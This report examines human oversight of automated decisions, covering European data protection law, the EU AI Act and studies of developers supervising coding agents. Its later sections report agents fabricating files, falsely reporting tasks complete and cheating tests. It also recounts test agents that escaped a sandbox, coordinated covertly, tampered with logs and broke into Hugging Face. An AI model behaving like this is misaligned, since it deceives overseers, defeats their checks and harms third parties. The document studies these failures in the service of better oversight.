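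The result is therefore compatible with the customs officer's failure, because the call workers had information besides the score. Two reports with the same score could sound quite different on the telephone, and the workers could also consult records, much like the port's register. The records were an imperfect check because the tool drew on them too. If an official had entered the wrong family's history, the score would have matched the records, and only the caller could have exposed the mistake.

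The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from the score the tool should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family, and the data don't show whether workers notice when this happens. Most of the errors were small. Some scores differed because the facts of a case changed, for example when the authorities identified a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered such facts, the recalculated score would partly reflect the decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

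The workers may also have corrected for errors without recognising any. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. If Allegheny's workers did the same, a score of 13 that should have been 18 did little damage because nobody was relying on it. This would be a useful safeguard, but it would not help with a machine whose advice people follow. The workers also do not seem to have discovered the fault itself, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. The researchers add that workers shown the data could have trusted the tool's version and stopped opening the original records.

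### When a signature counts as a decision in data protection law

Courts and regulators in Europe have had to decide how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can demand that a human intervene and contest the decision themselves.

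Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by hiring somebody to click "approve". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful and not just "a token gesture". The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

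*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) similarly defines human intervention by the competence and authority to change an output. The customs officer had the authority and may have had the competence. Under the guidelines, her approval would be doubtful only because she did not consider all the relevant data. The requirement to consider that data is therefore the most useful part of the test, but also the hardest for an outsider to verify.

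Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the gap remains wide. They argue that most AI systems involve a person at some point, so the resulting decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated processing, and the people affected may learn very little about them. They go slightly too far when they include the right of access among the rights that disappear. Anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds on them, whether or not a human took part in the decision. But they may lose the specific right to an account of the logic behind an automated decision, which matters more to someone who wants to know why a score was low.

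### SCHUFA and the weight of a score

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA disclosed little and argued that the lender made the decision. The lender could not explain the score either, because it had only bought it.

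The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the scoring company and the lender could each say the other was responsible, and neither would owe the applicant an explanation. In this case, the German judges had found that a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer loan.

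The ruling shifts attention from who signs the decision to how much the score influences it. Baum and Laux note that their analysis, which treats a required sign-off as a gate, does not settle whether a score legally counts as a decision. Even if every refusal needs a loan officer's sign-off, the legally important decision may already have been made when another company computed the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the loan officer has formal authority, but the score has most of the real authority.

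Override rates become relevant evidence under this approach, because a lender that departs from the score in one case out of 200 obviously draws strongly on it. The test measures only how much the lender depends on the score, and a lender may follow a score almost always because it is very accurate. People still need an explanation of accurate scores, if only to find out whether their own is an exception, so a score's accuracy is no objection to the ruling.

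### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The UK put a similar idea into law with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The government can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

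The act makes it harder to pass off a token approval as a human decision, but it also allows automated decisions more freely than the GDPR does. Except in cases that use sensitive data, such as health information, an organisation may generally automate a serious decision if it provides safeguards, including telling the person about the decision and letting them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An organisation therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decided. Whether applicants benefit depends on how well the person who intervenes afterwards can investigate, and on how the authorities interpret "meaningful". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, already used this word in its guidance. Wilson and colleagues complain that suppliers and researchers rarely make clear how they will make human involvement meaningful.

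### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act focuses on the overseer's abilities rather than the label on the decision. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include credit scoring, decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and police estimates of the risk that someone will become a victim of crime.

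Baum and Laux point out that lawyers commonly read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a person who can correct the process. An employee may satisfy one rule and not the other. A doctor who has to sign every insurance denial is in the loop, but if she gets 1.2 seconds for each, she cannot watch for anomalies.

Article 14 goes well beyond a right to refuse, but it does not expressly require an organisation to give overseers evidence that the system did not produce or select. A court might infer that duty from the requirement to detect anomalies. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, the act requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule could be much more effective if the second person has another photograph or a passport to compare than if both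 people look at the same blurred image.

None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery. So there are no inspections or fines yet that could show whether Article 14 improves oversight.

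### Oversight rules as cover for bad systems

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examines 41 such policies and doubts that they help at all. He argues that they share two flaws. First, they assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence does not support. Second, they appear to deal with the danger, which lets an agency adopt a program it would otherwise have had to reject or repair. Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and adds that the agencies can then avoid accountability for the harm.

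Suppose that a welfare agency wants to buy a program that wrongly rejects one application in ten. Ministers would probably refuse it without a reviewer, but they may accept it if a clerk "makes the final decision", even if she corrects only one error in 20. She would reduce wrongful rejections from 10 to 9.5 per cent of all applications. But the old procedure might have wrongly rejected only 5 per cent, so adding the clerk could nearly double wrongful rejections by making the program acceptable to ministers.

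This argument depends on what would have happened without the oversight rule, which is hard to establish. Poland's government might have introduced profiling even if nobody had promised that clerks would have the last word. Wilson and colleagues mention a proposed EU law on liability for AI that would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies a clear incentive to say that a human was in the loop. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, so it supports Green's reasoning about incentives but doesn't show that anyone acted on them.

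Allegheny County is the best counterexample to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. It does not refute Green's practical recommendation that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before they start. Allegheny could have offered fairly good evidence that its oversight worked, but a job centre whose clerks changed fewer than 1 result in 100 would have needed a separate study of its errors.

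In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein warns against treating oversight as one thing. He distinguishes rules that require a person as the final decision-maker, as the operator of a system, or as an input to a supply chain. He argues that organisations use all three to manage efficiency, compliance and liability. On this view, the rules may persist because they are useful to organisations, even if they do little to improve decisions.

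### Blame without control

Liability can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators had relied on a misleading light.

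A required signature makes such an outcome more likely, because it records who approved the decision but usually not what that person could see. If Cigna wrongly denied a claim, the file would contain a doctor's name, but the company's choices of program, accepted codes and workload would not appear next to it. Goldenfein mentions studies indicating that oversight rules improperly make humans responsible.

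In everyday work, blame often falls on the person who disagrees with the machine. The Polish clerks expected questions about the results they changed, not the ones they accepted. An employee in this position has good reason to follow the machine even when she doubts it, though her approvals may count against her if a scandal breaks later. Managers could reduce the pressure to agree by asking employees to explain a random sample of their acceptances as well as their overrides.

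### The case for a person who has to answer

Even if nearly all of this is true, there is still a good argument for having a named human decision-maker. Someone whose loan or benefit application has been rejected needs a person who will state the reasons and listen to new facts, and who can reverse the result. A court can question an official and order her to reconsider. Even an official who caught none of the machine's errors when she first signed gives applicants someone to complain to.

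An appeal can also be a better check than the original review, because it brings in evidence from outside the machine. The owner of container 4471 would know that the documents on file belonged to another firm. To act on such evidence, the official needs the power to reopen the case and the time to read what the applicant sends, but she need not have been able to spot the error herself. Poland's profiling scheme prioritized the wrong check. AlgorithmWatch reports that every result went through a clerk, but unemployed people had no right under the profiling law to challenge the result or demand that a human intervene.

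Many errors never lead to an appeal, because people appeal only if they know about a decision, suspect it is wrong and can manage the procedure. Hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour, and a child in danger cannot appeal against a low risk score. An organisation that relies on appeals to measure its errors will miss most of these cases.

Another Polish system, e-WUŚ, has checked since 2013 whether patients have public health insurance before they see a doctor. GISWatch reports that outdated and inaccurate data led to thousands of mistakes. The government responded by letting patients overrule the program. A patient listed as uninsured can sign a statement disagreeing, see the doctor anyway, and bring proof such as a payslip within two weeks. This works well in most cases, because what patients know about their own jobs is usually more accurate than the database, but it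 works badly for homeless people without papers and for migrants without a national identity number. In 2018 the Polish press reported that medical staff had turned away a Romani woman with a sick daughter after an error in the program, and that hostility towards Romani people had played a part.

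## What supervisors of AI agents see, and when

The clerks and call workers in these records judged one result at a time, but the supervisor of an AI agent has to judge a long series of actions as well as the result. An *AI agent* is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a whole task in many steps. It can run commands, open files and fetch web pages, and it uses what comes back to choose its next step. Most of the evidence so far concerns software developers, who use agents to write and test code.

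### A plan, a prompt, a log and a report

Suppose the port asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its register of containers. Before starting, the agent writes a *plan*: find entries with the same container number, keep the newest and delete the rest. Before a risky step, it pauses and shows a *permission prompt*, such as "Delete 3,112 entries?" The software around the agent keeps a *log* of every step, which may run to thousands of lines. When the agent has finished, it writes a *closing report*: "Removed 3,112 duplicates."

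But containers are reused for many voyages, so two entries with the same number may describe different cargoes. The agent has deleted records that the port needed, and the plan, the prompt, the log and the report are all consistent.

None of the four is an independent check on whether the entries were duplicates. The log comes closest because the agent does not normally write it. A supervisor could use it to find out that the agent deleted more than it reported, or never ran a test mentioned in the report. Somebody would have to compare a sample of the deleted entries with the shipping companies' papers to find out whether the deletions were right. A developer can similarly compare the finished code with the requirements, or run tests that the agent did not write.

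Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case that resembles the port's mix-up over container 4471. A user asked Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A permission prompt naming the wrong job would have looked much like one naming the right job, unless the user knew the job's exact name.

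### How often users approve

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so refusing 3 per cent of them does not show whether users catch the dangerous ones. Anthropic tested this through a research firm, which paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent.

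Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers protecting real projects might do better. But habit or tiredness seems a more likely explanation for the fall than low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

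A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or told the software to stop asking about commands. In response, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans from 14 August 2026. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the same test. Users who accept the new default have moved from approving individual actions (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop").

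*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), suggests that many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some actions without close review. The researchers asked about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or connecting to the internet, and 64 per cent of the developers often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

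Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because an action can do harm without leaving a trace in the code. An agent may send the contents of a password file elsewhere and still write a good program. Only 20 per cent of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Developers who knew about the danger were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues took account of how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely. For most types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also gave approval without close review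 more often than other developers did.

### The plan as a "faithful proxy"

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents to them, according to Anthropic, so they do not approve everything by habit. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and concerns what the developer wants. Some of the rejections are probably requests for a revision, but people evidently read plans more attentively than the hundredth command they are asked to approve.

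They may then rely on the plan too much. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most with at least seven years of programming experience. Several treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. One looked at the plan and the result and did not care what happened in between. Another said checking every step was impossible at the speed the work required. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly skimmed.

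Relying on the plan makes some sense. Developers often write it with the agent over several rounds, so they can correct a misunderstood goal before the agent writes any code. They also break large tasks into small ones, which limits how far an agent can stray. But the plan is written before the work is done, so reading it cannot show whether the agent departed from it. The developers knew that agents do this. One said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent.

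Developers described other shortcuts in the interviews. Some took passing tests as proof that code was correct, which is reasonable only if the tests cover what matters. One gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, although both could have misread it in the same way. Another had released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but had no way to test that impression.

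By contrast, one developer approved each line individually because colleagues made decisions that depended on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since agents produce more than anyone can read. But developers who took them could miss errors that a slower method would have caught. In the survey behind *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of coding agent, 13 of 21 experienced users worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

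### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People who approve fewer of an AI agent's steps may still supervise it just as closely. According to Blockchain News, a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

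A developer who no longer clicks through 200 harmless prompts may have more attention left when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* gives roughly this interpretation of the figures. If that is right, the experienced users supervise better than one would infer from the approval figures.

Some of the rise in interruptions would happen anyway, though, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that users had to approve every action by default, so some of the shift towards automatic approval may simply reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep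 using it.

The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. Wu and colleagues found that 65 per cent of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent because it had changed more than they had asked. Only 34 per cent stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who interrupt often may therefore keep the work on course and still let dangerous commands through.

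The survey also provides little evidence that developers who give agents more freedom compensate with other precautions. They approved actions without close review more often and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. None of these figures measures how often users catch problems, so we don't know whether users who watch and interrupt supervise better than those who approve every step.

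### How accurately agents describe their own work

Closing reports are often wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 per cent of developers said that they often saw agents report a task as complete when parts of it were missing or broken. An agent can make such a report without concealing anything. The port's agent, for example, reported 3,112 duplicates because it had correctly applied a bad rule.

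Some agents' reports conceal a failure. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task gave unsupported results, replaced a source they could not reach with another, or fabricated files. A fabricated file may reassure a supervisor more than a bare claim would, because the supervisor can open it.

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises findings on misbehaviour by AI agents from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. According to the summary, about 25 of 44 incidents involved deception, and in five of them the agent's actions could have fooled users even on closer review. All 44 were cases of misbehaviour, so the proportion doesn't show how often agents deceive in ordinary work. The summary also reports that at least 16 per cent of successful runs on hard test tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. A supervisor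 who saw only the results would have counted these runs as successes.

Many agents also produce *stated reasoning*, a running text about what they are doing and why. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that this text does not always reflect what drove the action, even though it seems to show the decision itself. One developer, speaking from impression rather than measurement, told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's explanation of its own behaviour was wrong about 10 per cent of the time and sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

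An agent's stated reasoning can still expose a problem. In one case from the summary of METR's findings, an agent that had cheated on a task widened a confidence interval to make the solution look plausible, and its stated reasoning referred to human review. A passage like this gives a supervisor good reason to be suspicious. Unremarkable reasoning is a much weaker reason to trust the work, because it might look the same whether or not the work was sound.

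Anthropic's engineers designed their automated check to read the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead the check to approve a bad action. Anthropic reports that the check did worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool outputs. The test set contained only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, so the result is tentative. But a human supervisor who starts with the agent's closing report is reading the text that the engineers withheld from the check.

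### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, which they were supposed to solve in an environment cut off from the internet. The agents searched for material that would help them pass. Readers of the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August can compare the agents' actions with what people in the company knew at the time.

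| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on an internal server and gained internet access they were not supposed to have | Around 26 May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the server | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the message board; the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
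| 4–5 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Responders found that agents had taken it over, and shut it down |
| 7–13 July | Resumed the tests, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | A second security tool alert started an investigation, but nobody yet saw a link with Hugging Face |
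| 20 July | | Investigators found Hugging Face passwords or keys among the agents' files and contacted the company |

The alert that led to the discovery concerned activity inside OpenAI's network that was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. Only the investigation that followed turned up the stolen credentials. Hugging Face, whose own findings were an independent check, then confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its inquiry. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim.

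The staff had the authority to intervene all along. They could have stopped the test on 27 June, and they shut down the server on 5 July. The responders in June also had some of the decisive information, because they knew about the message board. Yet OpenAI states that in early July neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents. The responders' knowledge had not reached those leaders, much as the American analyst's note about the school in Minab never reached the people choosing targets.

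The signs may also have been hard to interpret. Programs taking a hacking test would be expected to produce suspicious network traffic, so an alert might have looked much the same whether the agents were doing the exercise or leaving it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but adds that this is clearer in hindsight. That is a fair defense for missing a single alert, but a weaker one for resuming the tests on 7 July, two days after the company found that agents had taken over one of its servers.

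### Records that nobody had read

OpenAI had records, and after the attack it reviewed the actions, stated reasoning and final outputs of millions of past training and test runs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could also reconstruct much of what the agents had written to one another.

The agents exchanged too many messages for one person to read during the attack, which took three days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. At ten seconds per message, a person would have needed more than 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them all.

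Some of the messages were worth reading. A comment on the LessWrong version of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes an agent describing another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious. The agent that wrote this did not take part in the attack. Anyone who read this passage in time would have had a plain description of the attack, but it was one passage among a great many.

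The records were not entirely trustworthy either. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to get cheated solutions accepted. According to Noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A log is useful as evidence because the agent does not write it, and it loses this advantage once the agent can change it.

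OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It had left them out of these tests to measure what the models could do without them. The claim may be true, but OpenAI made it after the attack, when it already knew the details.

Outsiders have not tested OpenAI's account of who knew what. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their subject as the models' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and Greenblatt gives the same period. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude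 the observations in May and the discovery on 20 July.

METR has since called for independent investigations with deeper access to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents took steps to deceive people, and whether the problem goes back to particular training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. It would also be worth examining what the people in charge saw and did, as inquiries into accidents like the *Vincennes* shootdown have done.

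### Do agents wear down their supervisors?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies design agents in ways that make poor supervision likely. A user wants the task finished, but also has to approve risky steps, foresee their consequences and keep track of the plan. Information arrives faster than she can read it and in a form better suited to the program than to her. She begins to approve steps out of habit and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, gradually loses the skills she needs to notice a mistake.

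Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make matters worse over time. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which give later users even less reason to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it. So far, though, this is only an argument that the loop is possible. To show that it operates, researchers would have to find that agents' reports became smoother from one round of training to the next because users had stopped checking them.

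One objection the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though that task is very different from supervising an agent. In Anthropic's data, experienced users interrupt more, as one would expect if they had adapted, but the testers became less careful within a single session.

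Better explanations and fuller logs might help instead. Mitchell and colleagues agree in part, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that using them takes attention that tired supervisors lack. A better screen also won't shorten shifts or give supervisors expertise they don't have. The events at OpenAI support this view. The security tool raised an alert on 27 June and the responders found the message board. The information was therefore available, and the failure lay in what people concluded from it and whom they told.

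Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has yet shown that training can fulfill the most optimistic hope, which is to make agents so reliable that nobody has to watch them. They also doubt that training on people's ratings can achieve this, since the raters may be the same tired users whose judgment is in question. Their argument is weaker against training that tests an agent's work directly, for example by checking whether a program runs correctly, although the agents at OpenAI were trying to cheat a test of that kind.

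### Company records and developers' memories

Anthropic has records of far more real work than any survey could cover, but it decides which figures to publish. It released the 97 per cent approval rate and the testers' results in an article defending its decision to replace permission prompts with its own automated check. The figures may well be accurate, and they reflect poorly on a company that had relied on those prompts for safety. Its engineers also reported less favourable results, including that an earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of the 52 real cases, and said that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reviews every action carefully. Still, nobody outside the company can recalculate the approval rate or see which prompts it covers.

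Surveys have a different weakness, because they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. A developer who approves commands without looking can't reliably report how often they do it. Researchers also can't easily tell who is answering. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions, after discarding 251 solely because they were completed too quickly. One discarded answer began, "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that an AI wrote it.

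Interviews give more detail but cover fewer people. Twelve of the 17 developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and most had generous budgets and early access to new tools. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks in 2025, so skipping the monitoring did little harm, but it is riskier with an agent that works alone for hours.

Careless supervision is also often easy to remedy in software, because a developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file within seconds. Approving an edit quickly and checking the result later is therefore often reasonable. It is riskier when an agent could send out confidential data or delete the only copy of a record. About half of the developers in the survey worked with sensitive data, and 38 per cent worked on systems already in use, where some mistakes would affect other people before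 anyone could undo them.

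## Trials of ways to give supervisors a real check

Developers can often undo what they approved too quickly, but a supervisor who can't must catch the mistake before she approves it. Some remedies keep her attentive to evidence she already has, and others give her evidence she lacked. The wrong kind of remedy achieves little. The customs officer was attentive when she approved the seizure of container 4471, so a screen designed to hold her attention would not have shown her whose documents the system had used.

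### Planted errors

Few airport screeners ever see a real bomb in a bag, and people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of some passengers' bags. Many countries require it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022), and airports also use the results to identify officers who miss too many threats. The planted images give screeners a reason to keep looking, which helps with the condition that Sterz and colleagues call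 self-control, but they add no information about the real bags. Wolfe's result supports the reasoning behind the method, although his volunteers were not trained screeners.

The method depends on the planted images looking real. Some have visible artefacts or show implausible situations, which Riz à Porta and colleagues warn could make the method less effective. Screeners may learn to spot the artefacts without getting better at finding bombs.

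Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the output of AI agents in the same way. When a supervisor misses one, the organisation could give her a break, other work or more training. They have not tested this. Anthropic used dangerous commands to measure how often people catch planted errors, but did not try to train those people.

### An audit with 50 planted errors

Suppose the port now shows the officer the scan and the shipping documents, and wants to know how many of the machine's errors she catches. Over 25 shifts she handles 5,000 routine recommendations and refuses 100 of them, an override rate of 2 per cent. The port also slips in 50 recommendations that it knows to be wrong, and she refuses 20 of these, a detection rate of 40 per cent. With only 50 test cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 28 to 54 per cent.

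The port can use the detection rate to estimate how many errors got through, which it could not do from the override rate alone. It investigates the 100 routine recommendations she refused and finds that 80 were wrong. If she catches 40 per cent of errors, there were about 200 in total, so about 120 wrongful seizures went ahead. Given the uncertainty in her detection rate, that number is probably between 70 and 210.

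The port could then change something and repeat the audit, but only a large improvement would show. With 50 planted errors, the port could not tell whether a rise from 40 to 50 per cent was real or due to chance. It would need about 370 planted errors to measure the rate to within five percentage points.

The audit overstates how many errors the officer catches if she can recognise the planted cases. Suppose ten of the 50 have a container number in an outdated format, and she has learned that this marks a planted case. She refuses all ten, plus ten of the other 40. The audit still puts her catch rate at 40 per cent, but she catches only 25 per cent of the errors she can't recognise as planted. At that rate, about 240 wrongful seizures went ahead, twice the port's estimate. If she recognised every planted case, she would score 100 per cent and the port would learn nothing about how she handles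 real errors.

Planted cases can also mislead even when nobody recognises them. They may be easier or harder to spot than the machine's own errors, though the port can reduce this difference by copying errors it has found before. A burst of planted errors may make the officer more alert than usual, as frequent targets did for Wolfe's volunteers, so she may catch a larger share of errors during an audit than during the rest of the year. Planting errors all year, as airports do with threat images, avoids this.

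Somebody has to prepare the false cases and stop them from taking effect. This is easy with a seizure but dangerous with a list of military targets, where an audit would have to use a copy of the list. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers may start using the results to judge employees, who then have a reason to learn what the false cases look like.

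If the port had run this audit while the officer saw only one line per container, she would have caught planted errors only by chance. A manager who then sent her on a training course would have misread the result.

### Three months with eight tutors

An organisation must decide what counts as an error before it can plant one. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight university tutors who had no such standard. For three months they supervised an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each week they read at least five finished, anonymised conversations and commented on the assistant's behaviour.

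The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and one described it as "like a chore". They also doubted, with good reason, that their comments made any difference. The comments led to only one revision of the assistant's instructions, in week nine, because the lecturer wanted to check how good the comments were before exposing students to changes based on them.

In the same week, the researchers added several features to the tutors' screens. Tutors could now choose conversations by length and other criteria and share interesting ones with each other, and they liked both features. They could also receive comments on their feedback and message students. But they still could not tell whether their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen cannot make up for this. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the new features helped with self-control, but the tutors mainly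 lacked causal power.

The study had no planted errors and reports no detection rate, so it doesn't show whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes with the new screens. The tutors also used the screens for only about three weeks. The study is still useful evidence about what supervision is like after the first session, which most laboratory experiments don't cover.

The lack of a standard caused trouble throughout. One tutor realised they had seen something as a problem in one conversation and "as the opposite" in another. An interface can display a standard or show tutors where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. They also see a risk in learning from the conversations, which several tutors enjoyed. A supervisor who gets her ideas of a good answer from the machine is less able to judge it independently.

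### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Another remedy for inattention is to make the supervisor think before she sees the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who had to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient. Some had to decide first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked.

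These participants followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that lets its users choose may end up with a worse safeguard. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that deciding first leaves a record. If the port stored the officer's first answer, it could later compare her accuracy with the machine's and see how often she abandoned a correct answer. It could not get this information from her final approvals.

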